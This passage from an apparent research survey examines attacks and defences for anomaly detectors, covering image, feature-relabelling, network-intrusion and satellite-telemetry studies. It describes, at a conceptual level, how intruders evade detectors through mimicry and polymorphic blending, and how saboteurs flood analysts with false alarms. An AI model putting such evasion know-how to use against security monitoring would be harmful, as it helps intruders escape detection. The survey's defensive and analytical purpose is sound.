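The conflict arises when a normal point and an anomaly are close together relative to how far an attacker can move them. Suppose they are 1.5 apart and the attacker can move either by 1. To stop both attacks, the boundary would have to be more than 1 away from each point. That is impossible, so at least one of them can always cross it, and the designer can only choose which error to risk.

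### Where artificial anomalies should lie

The position of the artificial anomalies also affects which attack succeeds. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case where the normal data, real anomalies and artificial anomalies each form a bell-shaped cloud of the same size. The best classifier for the training data places a flat boundary halfway between the normal data and the artificial anomalies, but it is then tested on real anomalies.

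In an invented one-dimensional example, normal inputs are centred at 0 and real anomalies at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5.

| Centre of artificial anomalies | Threshold | False alarms, normal data attacked | Misses, anomalous data attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69% |

Artificial anomalies that are too far from the normal data leave the detector open to attacks on anomalous data, while placing them too close leaves it open to attacks on normal data. *RODEO* proves that, for small budgets, the combined error grows as the artificial anomalies move further out, provided they are at least as far from the normal data as the real anomalies.

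A second theorem concerns the variety of the artificial anomalies. If they all lie in one direction from the normal data, the classifier accepts real anomalies on the opposite side as normal, even without an attack. If they surround the normal data evenly, the best boundary is a closed sphere, which rejects anomalies in every direction.

The RODEO system tries to meet both conditions by turning normal images into nearby anomalies:

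1. A language tool finds words close in meaning to the name of the normal class. For "screw", it might find "nail". The system adds phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw", and discards words that are too close to the original.
2. An image generator starts from a normal image with noise added and removes the noise gradually. Meanwhile CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, steers the result towards one of the chosen words.
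3. A filter discards any generated image that still matches the name of the normal class too well.
4. A classifier undergoes adversarial training on the normal and generated images, and its output for the generated class serves as the anomaly score.

With one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the normal data, RODEO had a mean AUROC of 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.702 under a two-sided attack at 8/255. On MVTec AD, it had 0.615 and 0.149, even though the attack was limited to 2/255. Nafez and colleagues later tested RODEO on MVTec AD at 8/255 and measured an AUROC of 0.049 under attack.

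### Distorting normal images

Scratches and dents are easier to imitate by damaging part of an image than to describe in words. In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) make artificial anomalies by applying at least two heavy distortions to a normal image, such as shuffling pieces of it, rotating it, erasing parts, pasting patches elsewhere and blurring.

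Some distorted images, such as a rotated nut, may still look normal. To filter these out, the system, called COBRA, trains a network to recognise which distortion an image has undergone and uses the network's features to estimate how likely an image is under the normal data. It keeps a distorted image only if the image is less likely than about 95% of the normal training images, and otherwise distorts it again.

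The filter matters because wrong labels do extra harm in adversarial training. *FrameShield* (2025), a study of anomaly detection in video, explains that the attack exaggerates the features that contradict the label. If a normal image is labelled "anomalous", the attack makes it look even more normal, and the model then learns to reject it.

COBRA also changes the training loss. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image features, pulls two lightly edited versions of the same image together and pushes all other pairs apart. Some of those other pairs are two normal images, which the detector should keep close. COBRA's loss adds a term that pushes each normal image away from its own distorted copy, to focus training on the gap between normal and anomalous images. On MVTec AD, COBRA had an AUROC of 0.891 without an attack and 0.751 under a two-sided attack at 2/255.

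PatchGuard, the transformer-based detector of Nafez and colleagues, damages only a small part of the image. It uses a pretrained network to find the region that contains the object, picks a point there, places a tilted rectangle over it and distorts the pixels inside. Each side of the rectangle measures between 5% and 30% of the image's width or height. The rectangle marks exactly where the damage is, so the system can label each patch of the image as clean or damaged. Training can then attack the two kinds of patch in opposite directions.

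PatchGuard is trained with an extra loss term that makes the last layer of its transformer spread attention more evenly over the patches. Without this term, its AUROC under attack on MVTec AD fell from 0.711 to 0.607. Nafez and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the term, but they derive only an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs. An upper limit cannot show that the attacker needs a large perturbation, so the experiment is better evidence.

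### Comparing the results on factory images

The MVTec AD results below all come from two-sided PGD attacks with 1,000 steps, but the budgets differ.

| Detector | Budget | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 8/255 | 0.991 | 0.039 |
| PatchCore, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 0.923 | 0.143 |
| GLASS, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 0.842 | 0.267 |
| RODEO | 2/255 | 0.615 | 0.149 |
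| RODEO | 8/255 | 0.615 | 0.049 |
| COBRA | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| PatchGuard | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |

COBRA's 0.751 is higher than PatchGuard's 0.711, but PatchGuard was tested with an attack budget four times as large. PatchGuard's protection weakens its results when there is no attack, where it scores 0.11 below PatchCore. An operator who expects few attacks might not accept that loss.

Nafez and colleagues put an asterisk beside methods whose original design includes adversarial training. RODEO has an asterisk, so its 0.049 is the score of a defended detector. The contrast between 0.039 and 0.711 is partly due to comparing an undefended detector, PatchCore, with a defended one. The adversarially trained versions of PatchCore and GLASS are fairer comparisons. GLASS also creates artificial anomalies, yet its AUROC under attack was only 0.267.

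Most of PatchGuard's advantage over GLASS seems to come from the transformer and its training rather than from the artificial anomalies. When the researchers replaced PatchGuard's rectangles and kept the rest of the method, the AUROC under attack was 0.620 with anomalies from GLASS and 0.603 with simple cut-and-pasted patches.

Unlike the certified defences, these methods come with no proof of robustness, so a stronger attack might lower the figures. PatchGuard's results were consistent across attacks, though, with an AUROC on MVTec AD between 0.698 and 0.748 under three alternatives to PGD adapted from attacks on classifiers.

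Some of COBRA's results cannot reflect the strongest attack. Its AUROC rose under attack from 0.607 to 0.849 on photographs of carpet, and from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST. An attacker can always leave the images unchanged, so the strongest attack can never raise AUROC. Either the attack failed or the table contains errors. If the attack failed, the cause may be that COBRA's anomaly score depends on the most similar training image, which can make the gradients the attacker uses change abruptly.

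The main results for RODEO, COBRA and PatchGuard also don't show which type of error remains. Since the attacker altered both normal and anomalous samples, the errors behind an AUROC of 0.711 could be mostly false alarms, mostly misses or a mix of the two. This is a serious omission, because adversarial training on MNIST improved the two-sided figure while making anomalies easier to hide. The one-sided results for ATD show that reporting the two attacks separately is easy.

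### Anomalies unlike the artificial ones

A detector may learn to recognise artificial anomalies but not real ones. Two sets of experiments tested how much the choice of artificial anomalies matters. In the first, Mirzaei and colleagues changed only COBRA's artificial anomalies. The table gives the AUROC under a two-sided attack at 2/255. The last column uses one ImageNet class at a time as the normal data.

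| Artificial anomalies | MVTec AD | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 0.325 |
| Rotated images | 0.129 | 0.582 |
| Images with pasted patches | 0.708 | 0.434 |
| Images from Dream-OOD, a text-and-image generator | 0.364 | 0.641 |
| COBRA's filtered distortions | 0.751 | 0.570 |

Protection seems to depend on how closely the artificial anomalies resemble the test anomalies. Rotation barely helped on MVTec AD but worked well on ImageNet, while pasted patches did the reverse. This is probably because the anomalies in MVTec AD are mostly local faults, which resemble pasted patches, while those in ImageNet are different objects. Even COBRA's broad mixture gave less protection than Dream-OOD on ImageNet.

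The second set comes from the RODEO study, where Mirzaei and colleagues made similar substitutions. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC under attack was 0.693 with ImageNet photographs, almost as high as the 0.702 with RODEO's generated images. With random noise it was only 0.152. On MNIST, where photographs look nothing like the handwritten digits, it was 0.428 with ImageNet and 0.946 with RODEO. On MVTec AD, it was 0.000 with ImageNet. Generating images added little where ordinary photographs already resembled the test anomalies.

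This dependence is a problem for a real operator. Researchers can look at the faults in MVTec AD and choose distortions that imitate them, but a factory with a new product doesn't know how its parts will fail. Training on PatchGuard's altered rectangles may help a detector recognise scratches and stains but not a nut with the wrong thread. An attacker who knows which distortions the defender used could also start from a fault that those distortions don't cover.

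*Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) warns that a single rule for making artificial anomalies covers too few cases and can bias the boundary. Its detector trains on several kinds at once, including points far from all the data, points unusual only within their neighbourhood and points near the boundary. This variety should widen coverage, but it is not evidence of robustness to attack.

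*ROAST* (2026) protects anomaly detectors for medical sensors by adding attacked examples to the training data, but only from the less vulnerable patients. This widens the accepted region by a moderate amount. Training only on those patients' normal data made the region too tight, and adding attacked examples indiscriminately made it too broad. ATD's experiment with points in a plane showed the same trade-off, as protecting one group moved the boundary closer to the other.

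### Building on a pretrained network

Some defences avoid artificial anomalies by using features from a network pretrained on many kinds of images. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses a network adversarially trained on ImageNet. Without further training, its detector, ZARND, stores the features of the normal images and scores a new image by the distances from its features to the nearest stored ones.

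The researchers also ran ZARND with features from an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, the AUROC under attack was 0.624 with the adversarially trained network and 0.000 with the ordinary one. Without an attack, the figures were 0.897 and 0.939. Robust features can therefore carry over to classes the network was not trained to recognise as normal. They helped less with factory faults: ZARND's AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.301 at 2/255, and Nafez and colleagues measured 0.110 at 8/255.

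In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk use a two-part defence that leaves the detector's pretrained network unchanged. The network is DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, and the detector has one to eight normal reference images.

DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and an attacker tunes the perturbation to this grid. The PatchShift defence shifts the image slightly, which can disrupt the perturbation. It scores the original image and seven randomly shifted versions, each moved by up to seven pixels in each direction. It then takes the median of the eight scores for each patch and smooths the resulting map.

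FeaturePurifier is a small network that is meant to turn the features of an attacked patch back into those of the original. It trains on each reference image together with four noisy copies and one attacked copy. A second loss term penalises changes to features that are already clean.

| Benchmark | No attack, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
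| MVTec AD | 0.977 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.895 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.763 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

These AUROCs are for four reference images and a budget of 8/255. On MVTec AD, the defence did not worsen ordinary detection, and with eight reference images its AUROC under attack rose to 0.826. Khan and Krawczyk also tested PatchGuard against a 20-step attack at the same budget. The frozen network did better on MVTec AD (0.762 against 0.683), while PatchGuard did better on VisA (0.758 against 0.618) and MPDD (0.706 against 0.594). PatchGuard had the full set of normal training images, while DINOv2 benefited from large-scale pretraining.

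Whole-image detection on MVTec AD depended mainly on FeaturePurifier, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.784, slightly more than the two parts together. PatchShift alone reached 0.537. Adding PatchShift to FeaturePurifier improved fault localization, raising the PRO score from 0.528 to 0.644.

FeaturePurifier again has the problem of one-sided training. Its reference images are all normal, so its training attacks only raise the scores of normal patches and never disguise a real defect such as a scratch. Khan and Krawczyk report only two-sided results, so it is unclear whether the defence prevents missed anomalies or mainly prevents false alarms.

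Their adaptive attack accounts for the defence by averaging the gradient over ten random shifts at each step, approximating the shift operation and following the gradient through FeaturePurifier. It reduced the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.671 on MVTec AD but did slightly less damage than the plain attack on VisA. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the plain attack, so the VisA result suggests that the adaptive attack was not the strongest possible.

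Khan and Krawczyk's test does not rule out the possibility that the defence works merely by spoiling the attacker's gradients, although they conclude that it does. The detector still relies on a nearest-neighbour search, so the adaptive attack presumably still needed the DistanceProbe, a learned stand-in whose gradients may be poor near a real fault. An attacker with a better stand-in, or one who uses many queries instead of gradients, could do more damage.

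## Feature experiments: what one-class classifiers learn that attacks exploit

Defences try to stop a detector from reacting to small changes in its input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary classifiers react to such changes because doing so makes them more accurate. Images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but help predict the right label. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can alter the faint patterns without visibly changing the image.

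Lau and colleagues tested whether this account also explains attacks on a one-class classifier. They concluded that it sometimes doesn't, because some of the patterns their attacks exploited did not help recognise the normal class.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With y again +1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalous ones, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

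E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be higher for normal inputs than for anomalous ones. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature that does not meet this condition even with γ = 0 is called useful but non-robust.

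The invented figures below describe three features of nut photographs. The third column shows how far an attacker can move each feature within the budget.

| Feature | Average of y · f | Largest shift | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the nut | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine grain of the metal | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Camera noise | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The outline is useful and robust. The grain is useful but non-robust, so relying on it makes a detector more accurate but also easier to attack. Relying on camera noise makes a detector easier to attack without making it more accurate. Ilyas and colleagues attribute attacks to features like the grain, and Lau and colleagues argue that one-class classifiers also learn features like the camera noise.

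### The relabelling test

Nobody can list the features of a large network and check each one, so Ilyas and colleagues devised an indirect test:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new label at random.
3. Attack each image, within a small budget, until the classifier outputs the new label.
4. Train a second classifier on the attacked images and their new labels.
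5. Test the second classifier on original images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled because, for example, a picture of a dog is marked "cat". Only the attack's changes to the images predict the label. If the second classifier can recognise real cats, the attack must have added something that real cats have.

On CIFAR-10, the second classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and got 62.0%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in five sets of medical images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On a two-class pneumonia dataset, the second classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6%, compared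 with 50% for guessing.

With random labels, an attack towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust cat features, and the second classifier could learn from those. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features. Trained on the attacked images, it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that avoids this problem by moving each class to one fixed other class, so that every cat might be labelled "dog". The visible content of each image is then paired with the wrong label. Their second classifier still scored 43.7% in this version, while Goh's linear classifier scored only 6.8%, below chance.

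Some attacks exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack designed to mislead one network but not ten others trained on the same data. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A second classifier trained on the attacked images scored 2.5% on the original ones. Such attacks exploit quirks of a single trained network, which Nakkiran calls bugs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features explain every attack.

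The budget affects which weakness an attack exploits. Crawford and colleagues checked whether successful PGD attacks on one CIFAR-10 network also changed the output of four others trained the same way. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the attacks had almost no effect on the other four, which suggests that they exploited a bug in the attacked network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

### Lau and colleagues' drone detector

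Lau and colleagues trained their detector on 328 images of drones, the normal class, and 328 images of known anomalies (110 birds, 109 bald eagles and 109 airliners). They used three small networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNetV3-small (3 million parameters), EfficientNetB0 (5.3 million) and ResNet18 (11 million). They froze each network and trained only a small classifier on top of it, repeating the training three times.

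This classifier uses the bump function that Lau, Seck and colleagues recommend for anomaly detection. In its simplest form, the function is exp(−z²/2). It peaks at z = 0 and falls on both sides, which helps the classifier form a closed region around the drones.

The test set had 100 drones, new images of the known anomalies, and several kinds of anomaly absent from the detector's training. Vultures and airships resemble the known anomalies because they also fly. Jeeps and cranes (the machines) differ in content. Aeroplanes, birds and trucks from CIFAR-10 also differ in image quality, with much lower resolution.

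Lau and colleagues measured average precision, the area under a curve that plots the share of "drone" verdicts that are correct against the share of drones found. Its chance level, unlike that of AUROC, depends on the mix of test images. The chance level is 0.256 for drones against birds and 0.035 for drones against all the anomalies together.

On unaltered images, all three networks did far better than chance. ResNet18 scored 0.975 for drones against birds, and EfficientNetB0 scored 0.966. Performance dropped most on jeeps and cranes, so unfamiliar content was a bigger problem than unfamiliar image quality.

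### Why the attacks needed a large budget

The multi-class studies' ℓ2 budget of 0.25 did not work against this detector, and their ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 worked only mildly. Lau and colleagues therefore raised the ℓ∞ budget to 0.25, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. This reduced average precision against all anomalies to 0.173 for ResNet18, 0.095 for MobileNetV3 and 0.048 for EfficientNetB0.

They suggest that one-class classification may be an easier task, which would make the learned features more robust. But the ℓ2 result could also come from image size. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, changes each value by about 1.1 brightness steps. The same budget changes each value by less than 0.2 steps when spread over a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for such pretrained networks.

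The ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 may also have been weak because of its step size. Lau and colleagues report a PGD step size of 0.1, about six times the whole budget. If they kept this step size for the small budget, each step pushed pixels to the edge of the allowed range, and the attack could not make finer adjustments. Other one-class detectors have failed under much smaller ℓ∞ budgets, so the drone detector is weak evidence that one-class features are generally more robust.

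### Results of the relabelling test on drones

For the relabelling test, Lau and colleagues gave every image, including the test images, a random label of "drone" or "not a drone" and attacked it towards that label. They then trained a new model on the attacked training images and tested it on both attacked and original images. The table shows its average precision.

| Network | Attacked test images, budget 0.25 | Original test images, budget 0.25 | Original test images, budget 0.5 |
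|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| MobileNetV3-small | 0.996 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.496 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| ResNet18 | 0.998 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

Lau and colleagues judge the usefulness of non-robust features mainly by the attacked test images. They conclude that MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 had learned useful non-robust features, while those EfficientNetB0 had learned were useless for the task. They add that a network's size does not predict which kind it learns, since EfficientNetB0 is the middle-sized of the three.

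But the attacked test images are a poor measure of usefulness. Their labels are random, so a model can score 0.998 by detecting which way the attack pushed each image, without having learned anything about drones. Ilyas and colleagues tested on original images for this reason. When tested the same way, the new models for all three networks were close to chance at both large budgets.

Despite its overall score, the new ResNet18 model beat chance on some anomalies at a budget of 0.25. It scored 0.475 for drones against birds (chance is 0.256) and 0.672 for drones against CIFAR-10 aeroplanes (chance is 0.250), but only 0.172 against jeeps (chance is 0.245). Ranking even a few hundred jeeps above most drones sharply lowers the model's overall precision. The model had evidently learned something from the attacked images that separated drones from some anomalies, although with CIFAR-10 this could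 simply have been the difference in resolution.

### Whether the exploited features were really useless

The EfficientNetB0 result may reflect a failure of training. At a budget of 0.5, its new model scored exactly at chance on every kind of original image in all three runs, as happens when a model gives every image the same score. If training failed, we can't tell from this result whether there was anything useful to learn. This explanation is less certain at a budget of 0.25, where the scores varied a little.

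EfficientNetB0 also did better when the attack was weaker. At 4/255, its new model scored 0.647 on attacked images of drones and airliners, where chance is 0.5. If the large attacks had failed because they exploited bugs, this would be the opposite of what Crawford and colleagues found: bugs are common at small budgets and become rare as the budget grows.

Large budgets also undermine the test's assumption that the attack leaves the visible content unchanged. Suppose a drone has a brightness of 0.3 and the sky behind it has a brightness of 0.8. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker can brighten the drone and darken the sky until both are at 0.55, which makes the drone disappear.

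At 0.5 the distinction between robust and non-robust features breaks down entirely. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker can turn any image into the same grey square g. The average under attack is then at most

E[ y · f(g) ] = f(g) · E[ y ],

which is zero if the two classes are equally common. No feature can be robustly useful at that budget, not even the presence of a drone.

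Pretraining makes the results harder to interpret. ImageNet includes eagles, airliners, jeeps and cranes, so the frozen networks had already been trained on several of the test classes. Lau and colleagues reply that the detector did worse on jeeps and cranes than on CIFAR-10 images, which the networks had not been trained on. This is a reasonable defence of the detection scores, but not of the relabelling test. The new model probably used the same frozen network as the original, in which case it started with the features the attack had manipulated. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained weights because these weights would introduce additional features.

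The small training set could also explain the poor scores on original images. The new models had 656 training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. A useful feature can be too faint to learn from a few hundred examples. The pneumonia result makes it less likely that having only two labels is the problem.

Finally, the test mixes the two attacks. It pushes about half the drones towards "not a drone" and about half the anomalies towards "drone". It pushes the remaining images further into their own class, which no evasion attack would do. An untargeted attack doesn't have to make a drone resemble any real anomaly, so the new model might learn little about birds or jeeps from the altered drones. The known anomalies used in training may have reduced this problem, but we can't tell by how much from a single score.

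These problems leave the main claim of Lau and colleagues possible but unproven. A stronger test would use small budgets, swap every label instead of choosing at random, and report each direction separately. Both 2026 studies used ordinary classifiers, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a one-class classifier.

### Features learned without labels

Lau and colleagues trained their detector with labels, but most one-class detectors learn without them, for example by reconstructing images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, give a reason to expect the two kinds of detector to differ. They built two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only the robust features of a classifier trained with labels and the other with only its non-robust features. They then trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching edited copies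 of the same image, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise.

Li and colleagues scored each network by training a linear classifier on its features and dividing the accuracy by that of the same method trained on ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases, robust features kept 79.1% of the accuracy and non-robust features only 30.7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

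The experiment changed how the networks learned but not which objects they had to recognise, although Lau and colleagues describe this finding as poor transfer to other tasks. It suggests that the features an attack exploits in a drone detector trained with labels may differ from those it exploits in an autoencoder. The training method also matters to an attacker who builds a substitute model. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between models trained by different methods.

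*Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection* (Mai, Davies and Griffin, 2021) studied detectors trained only on normal data. Their method trains a "student" network to copy the output of a fixed "teacher" network on normal images. The student never learns to copy the teacher on anomalies, so the squared difference between their outputs serves as the anomaly score. The paper compared teachers with different training and measured brittleness by the average gradient of the score on normal images, adjusted for the spread of the outputs.

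Detectors with more brittle features tended to have a higher AUROC. On X-ray images of parcels, some of which contained firearms, a teacher trained to recognise image rotations gave an AUROC of 0.964 and a brittleness of 0.0045, compared with 0.736 and 0.0012 for an untrained teacher. But the relationship was loose. With single CIFAR-10 classes as normal data, a rotation teacher had a much higher AUROC than an untrained one (0.854 against 0.601) despite slightly lower brittleness.

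Mai and colleagues suggest that brittle features capture directions in which normal data barely vary, so that even a small deviation stands out. A simple score shows how this would help both the detector and the attacker:

s(x) = sum over i of ( (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ )²,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of measurement i among normal inputs. Suppose one measurement of a nut has σ = 0.01 and another has σ = 0.2. A fault that shifts the first by 0.05 adds 25 to the score of an otherwise average nut, while the same shift in the second adds only 0.06. The first measurement is therefore far better at exposing small faults. But an attacker can also add 25 to a good nut's score by shifting that measurement by 0.05, or hide the fault by shifting it back. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two bell-shaped classes, where vulnerability comes from the mismatch between this kind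 of distance and the ℓ2 distance that limits the attacker.

The results from Mai and colleagues are the best available evidence that useful non-robust features exist in detectors trained only on normal data, but they are indirect because the study ran no attacks. It also measured gradients only on normal images, so the results are more informative about false alarms than about misses.

Detectors can also rely on the wrong features without any attack. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a model meant to respond to horses that gave its highest scores to a watermark in the corner of many horse photographs. The watermark was useful on that dataset, but an attacker could exploit it by cropping the corner, which changes a few pixels a lot rather than all of them slightly. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found such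 errors to be widespread and attributed them more to the detectors' structure than to the data, because the structure kept detectors from learning the relevant features even with plenty of data. These findings support Lau and colleagues' suspicion that a detector can perform well for the wrong reasons, but they do not show that small perturbations exploit those reasons.

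## Tests under real-world constraints: networks, industrial plants and medical sensors

An attacker can set each pixel of a photograph to any value and still have a valid image, but a program with one wrong byte may crash, and a network packet with one wrong field may never reach its destination. An intruder who disguises malicious traffic needs it to keep working. A perturbation budget does not ensure this, because it limits only the size of a change.

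### Inputs that stay valid and keep their effect

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a detector that judges programs by the requests they send to the operating system. Changing a "write file" request into a "read file" request alters a single item, but the malicious program may then no longer do what its author intended. The size of such a change is also unclear, because there is no obvious norm for deciding whether a request to read a file or a request to write a system setting differs more from a request to write a file.

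For data like these, a better statement of the attacker's problem is

x* = argmax over x′ in V(x) of y · s(x′),

where V(x) is the set of valid inputs that still have the effect the attacker needs, s is the anomaly score, and y is again +1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalous ones. In the image attacks, V(x) is simply every image within ε of x. For network traffic, V(x) may leave out an input that differs from x by one byte and include one that is ten times as long.

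In an industrial plant, sensor readings also have to agree with each other. A pump that is off has no speed, and the level of a tank depends on what flows in and out. An attacker who falsifies one reading may have to falsify several others to match.

These constraints hinder attacks by ruling out many small changes, but they allow large ones because an intruder does not care whether the disguised traffic resembles the original.

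### Blending in with normal behaviour

Security researchers studied attacks of this kind long before the work on images. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) examined pH, a detector that learns which short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) a program normally makes. Their mimicry attack does its harm using only sequences that the detector has already learned. They modified an existing exploit until pH no longer detected it.

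The attack succeeded because pH ignored the details of each call, such as which file a program opened, and nearly every type of call could serve as harmless filler. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and roughly what it had learned. They considered this realistic because the same software behaves similarly on different machines.

In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), Fogla, Sharif and colleagues attacked PAYL, a network anomaly detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. They showed that an attacker can re-encode a malicious packet so that its byte frequencies match those of normal packets and it still does its damage. The re-encoding must not make the packet suspiciously long.

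Fogla and colleagues note that, in theory, the attacker needs only one normal packet to copy, provided the detector accepts that packet. Similarly, for the ball in 100 dimensions, a single normal example gave the attacker a good enough direction. *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, a forerunner of this work, tested a worm that imitates normal traffic against PAYL and two other anomaly detectors, and none of them caught it reliably.

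Perdisci (2006) proposed combining several one-class classifiers as a defence, so that a blended packet would have to match several descriptions of normal traffic. This narrows the accepted region, but a malicious packet can still match every description, because none of them measures harm.

### Who gains from each attack

Intruders use mimicry and blending, which are attacks on anomalous data, to avoid detection. Attacks on normal data suit a saboteur, who gains if operators waste time on false alarms or stop trusting the detector.

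| System | Possible gain from hiding an anomaly | Possible gain from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Computer network | An intrusion continues unseen | Analysts investigate harmless traffic |
| Water plant | Operators do not notice tampering with pumps or valves | Operators halt a healthy plant |
| Satellite | A fault or interference goes unnoticed | Engineers look for a fault that does not exist |
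| Patient monitor | A false reading influences treatment | The system holds back genuine readings |

False alarms can also hide a real attack, as in the bank's review queue, even if analysts do not rank alarms by score. Suppose that a network's detector raises 100 false alarms a day and its analysts can check 200. If an intrusion triggers an alarm, the analysts will see it. But if a saboteur causes 10,000 more false alarms and the analysts pick 200 of the 10,101 alarms at random, they have about a 2% chance of checking the real one. The detector's miss rate has not changed, because it flagged the intrusion, but the analysts will probably not see that alarm.

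*ROAST*, the 2026 study of detectors for patient data, cites evidence that hospital staff exposed to many unhelpful alarms respond more slowly to the next important one. A saboteur might even hope that operators switch a detector off. None of the attack experiments below measures how operators react, so the size of this danger is unknown.

A saboteur who wants to trigger an alarm often doesn't need a subtle perturbation. Anyone who can send traffic to a network can send strange but harmless traffic, and anyone who controls a sensor can make it report an absurd value. Small changes are useful if the saboteur wants the alarm to look baseless, because an engineer who inspects the data and finds nothing unusual is likely to blame the detector.

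### Both attacks on a network detector

Kitsune is an intrusion detector designed to be light enough to run on network switches. It describes each packet and the current state of its connection with about 100 statistics and passes these to a set of small autoencoders. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one anomaly score. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) used recorded traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, to test attacks meant to make Kitsune flag normal traffic or accept malicious traffic.

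The paper is inconsistent about which attack direction each result belongs to. It defines an "integrity" attack as one that hides malicious traffic, but then says the integrity attacks started from benign inputs. The table below uses the starting inputs to assign each result a direction. This reading also fits Clements and colleagues' explanation of their results, that the threshold lay much closer to the benign data than to the malicious data.

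| Attack method | Success, normal data attacked | Features changed | Success, anomalous data attacked | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step on every feature | 100% | 100 | 4% | 100 |
| JSMA, changes the most influential features | 100% | 2.33 | 0% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner, seeks a short ℓ2 distance | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Elastic net, seeks a small total change | 100% | 1.21 | 100% | 8.74 |

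On this reading, false alarms were much easier to cause than misses, as with the MNIST autoencoder. The contrast is sharper because the normal inputs were a random sample, while the attack meant to cause misses used the 1,000 inputs with scores closest to the threshold, which should have been the easiest to push across. If the printed labels are right and the description of the inputs is wrong, the conclusion is reversed.

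The elastic net attack on Kitsune altered an average of only 1.21 features out of 100, but the most altered feature moved by an average of 4.49. Kitsune scales each feature so that its training values range from 0 to 1, so this change was more than four times that range. Traffic with such an extreme value is arguably no longer normal, in which case the detector is right to flag it. An ℓ0 budget counts only the number of altered features and does not measure the size of the change.

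Clements and colleagues altered the statistics directly and did not produce traffic that would generate the altered values. An attacker controls packets, and one packet can affect many statistics at once, so it may be impossible to change one statistic alone. They acknowledge that the size of a change in the statistics does not directly correspond to the size of the change needed on the network. They also did not test how the altered traffic would affect the receiving machine.

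### False alarms from small changes to telemetry

Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, used much smaller changes to attack detectors that monitor readings from spacecraft, servers and industrial equipment. They scaled each series to a standard deviation of 1 and changed each value by at most 0.1 (the ℓ∞ budget).

CLMPPCA, one of the detectors attacked, monitors the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. It predicts the next readings and treats a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. PGD multiplied the mean error by between 5 and 42 across the satellite's ten subsystems, which put it above the threshold in every subsystem. Attacks computed on a simpler substitute model also transferred to CLMPPCA. In one subsystem, the error rose from 0.081 to 3.391 with full knowledge of the detector and to 1.630 with the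 substitute.

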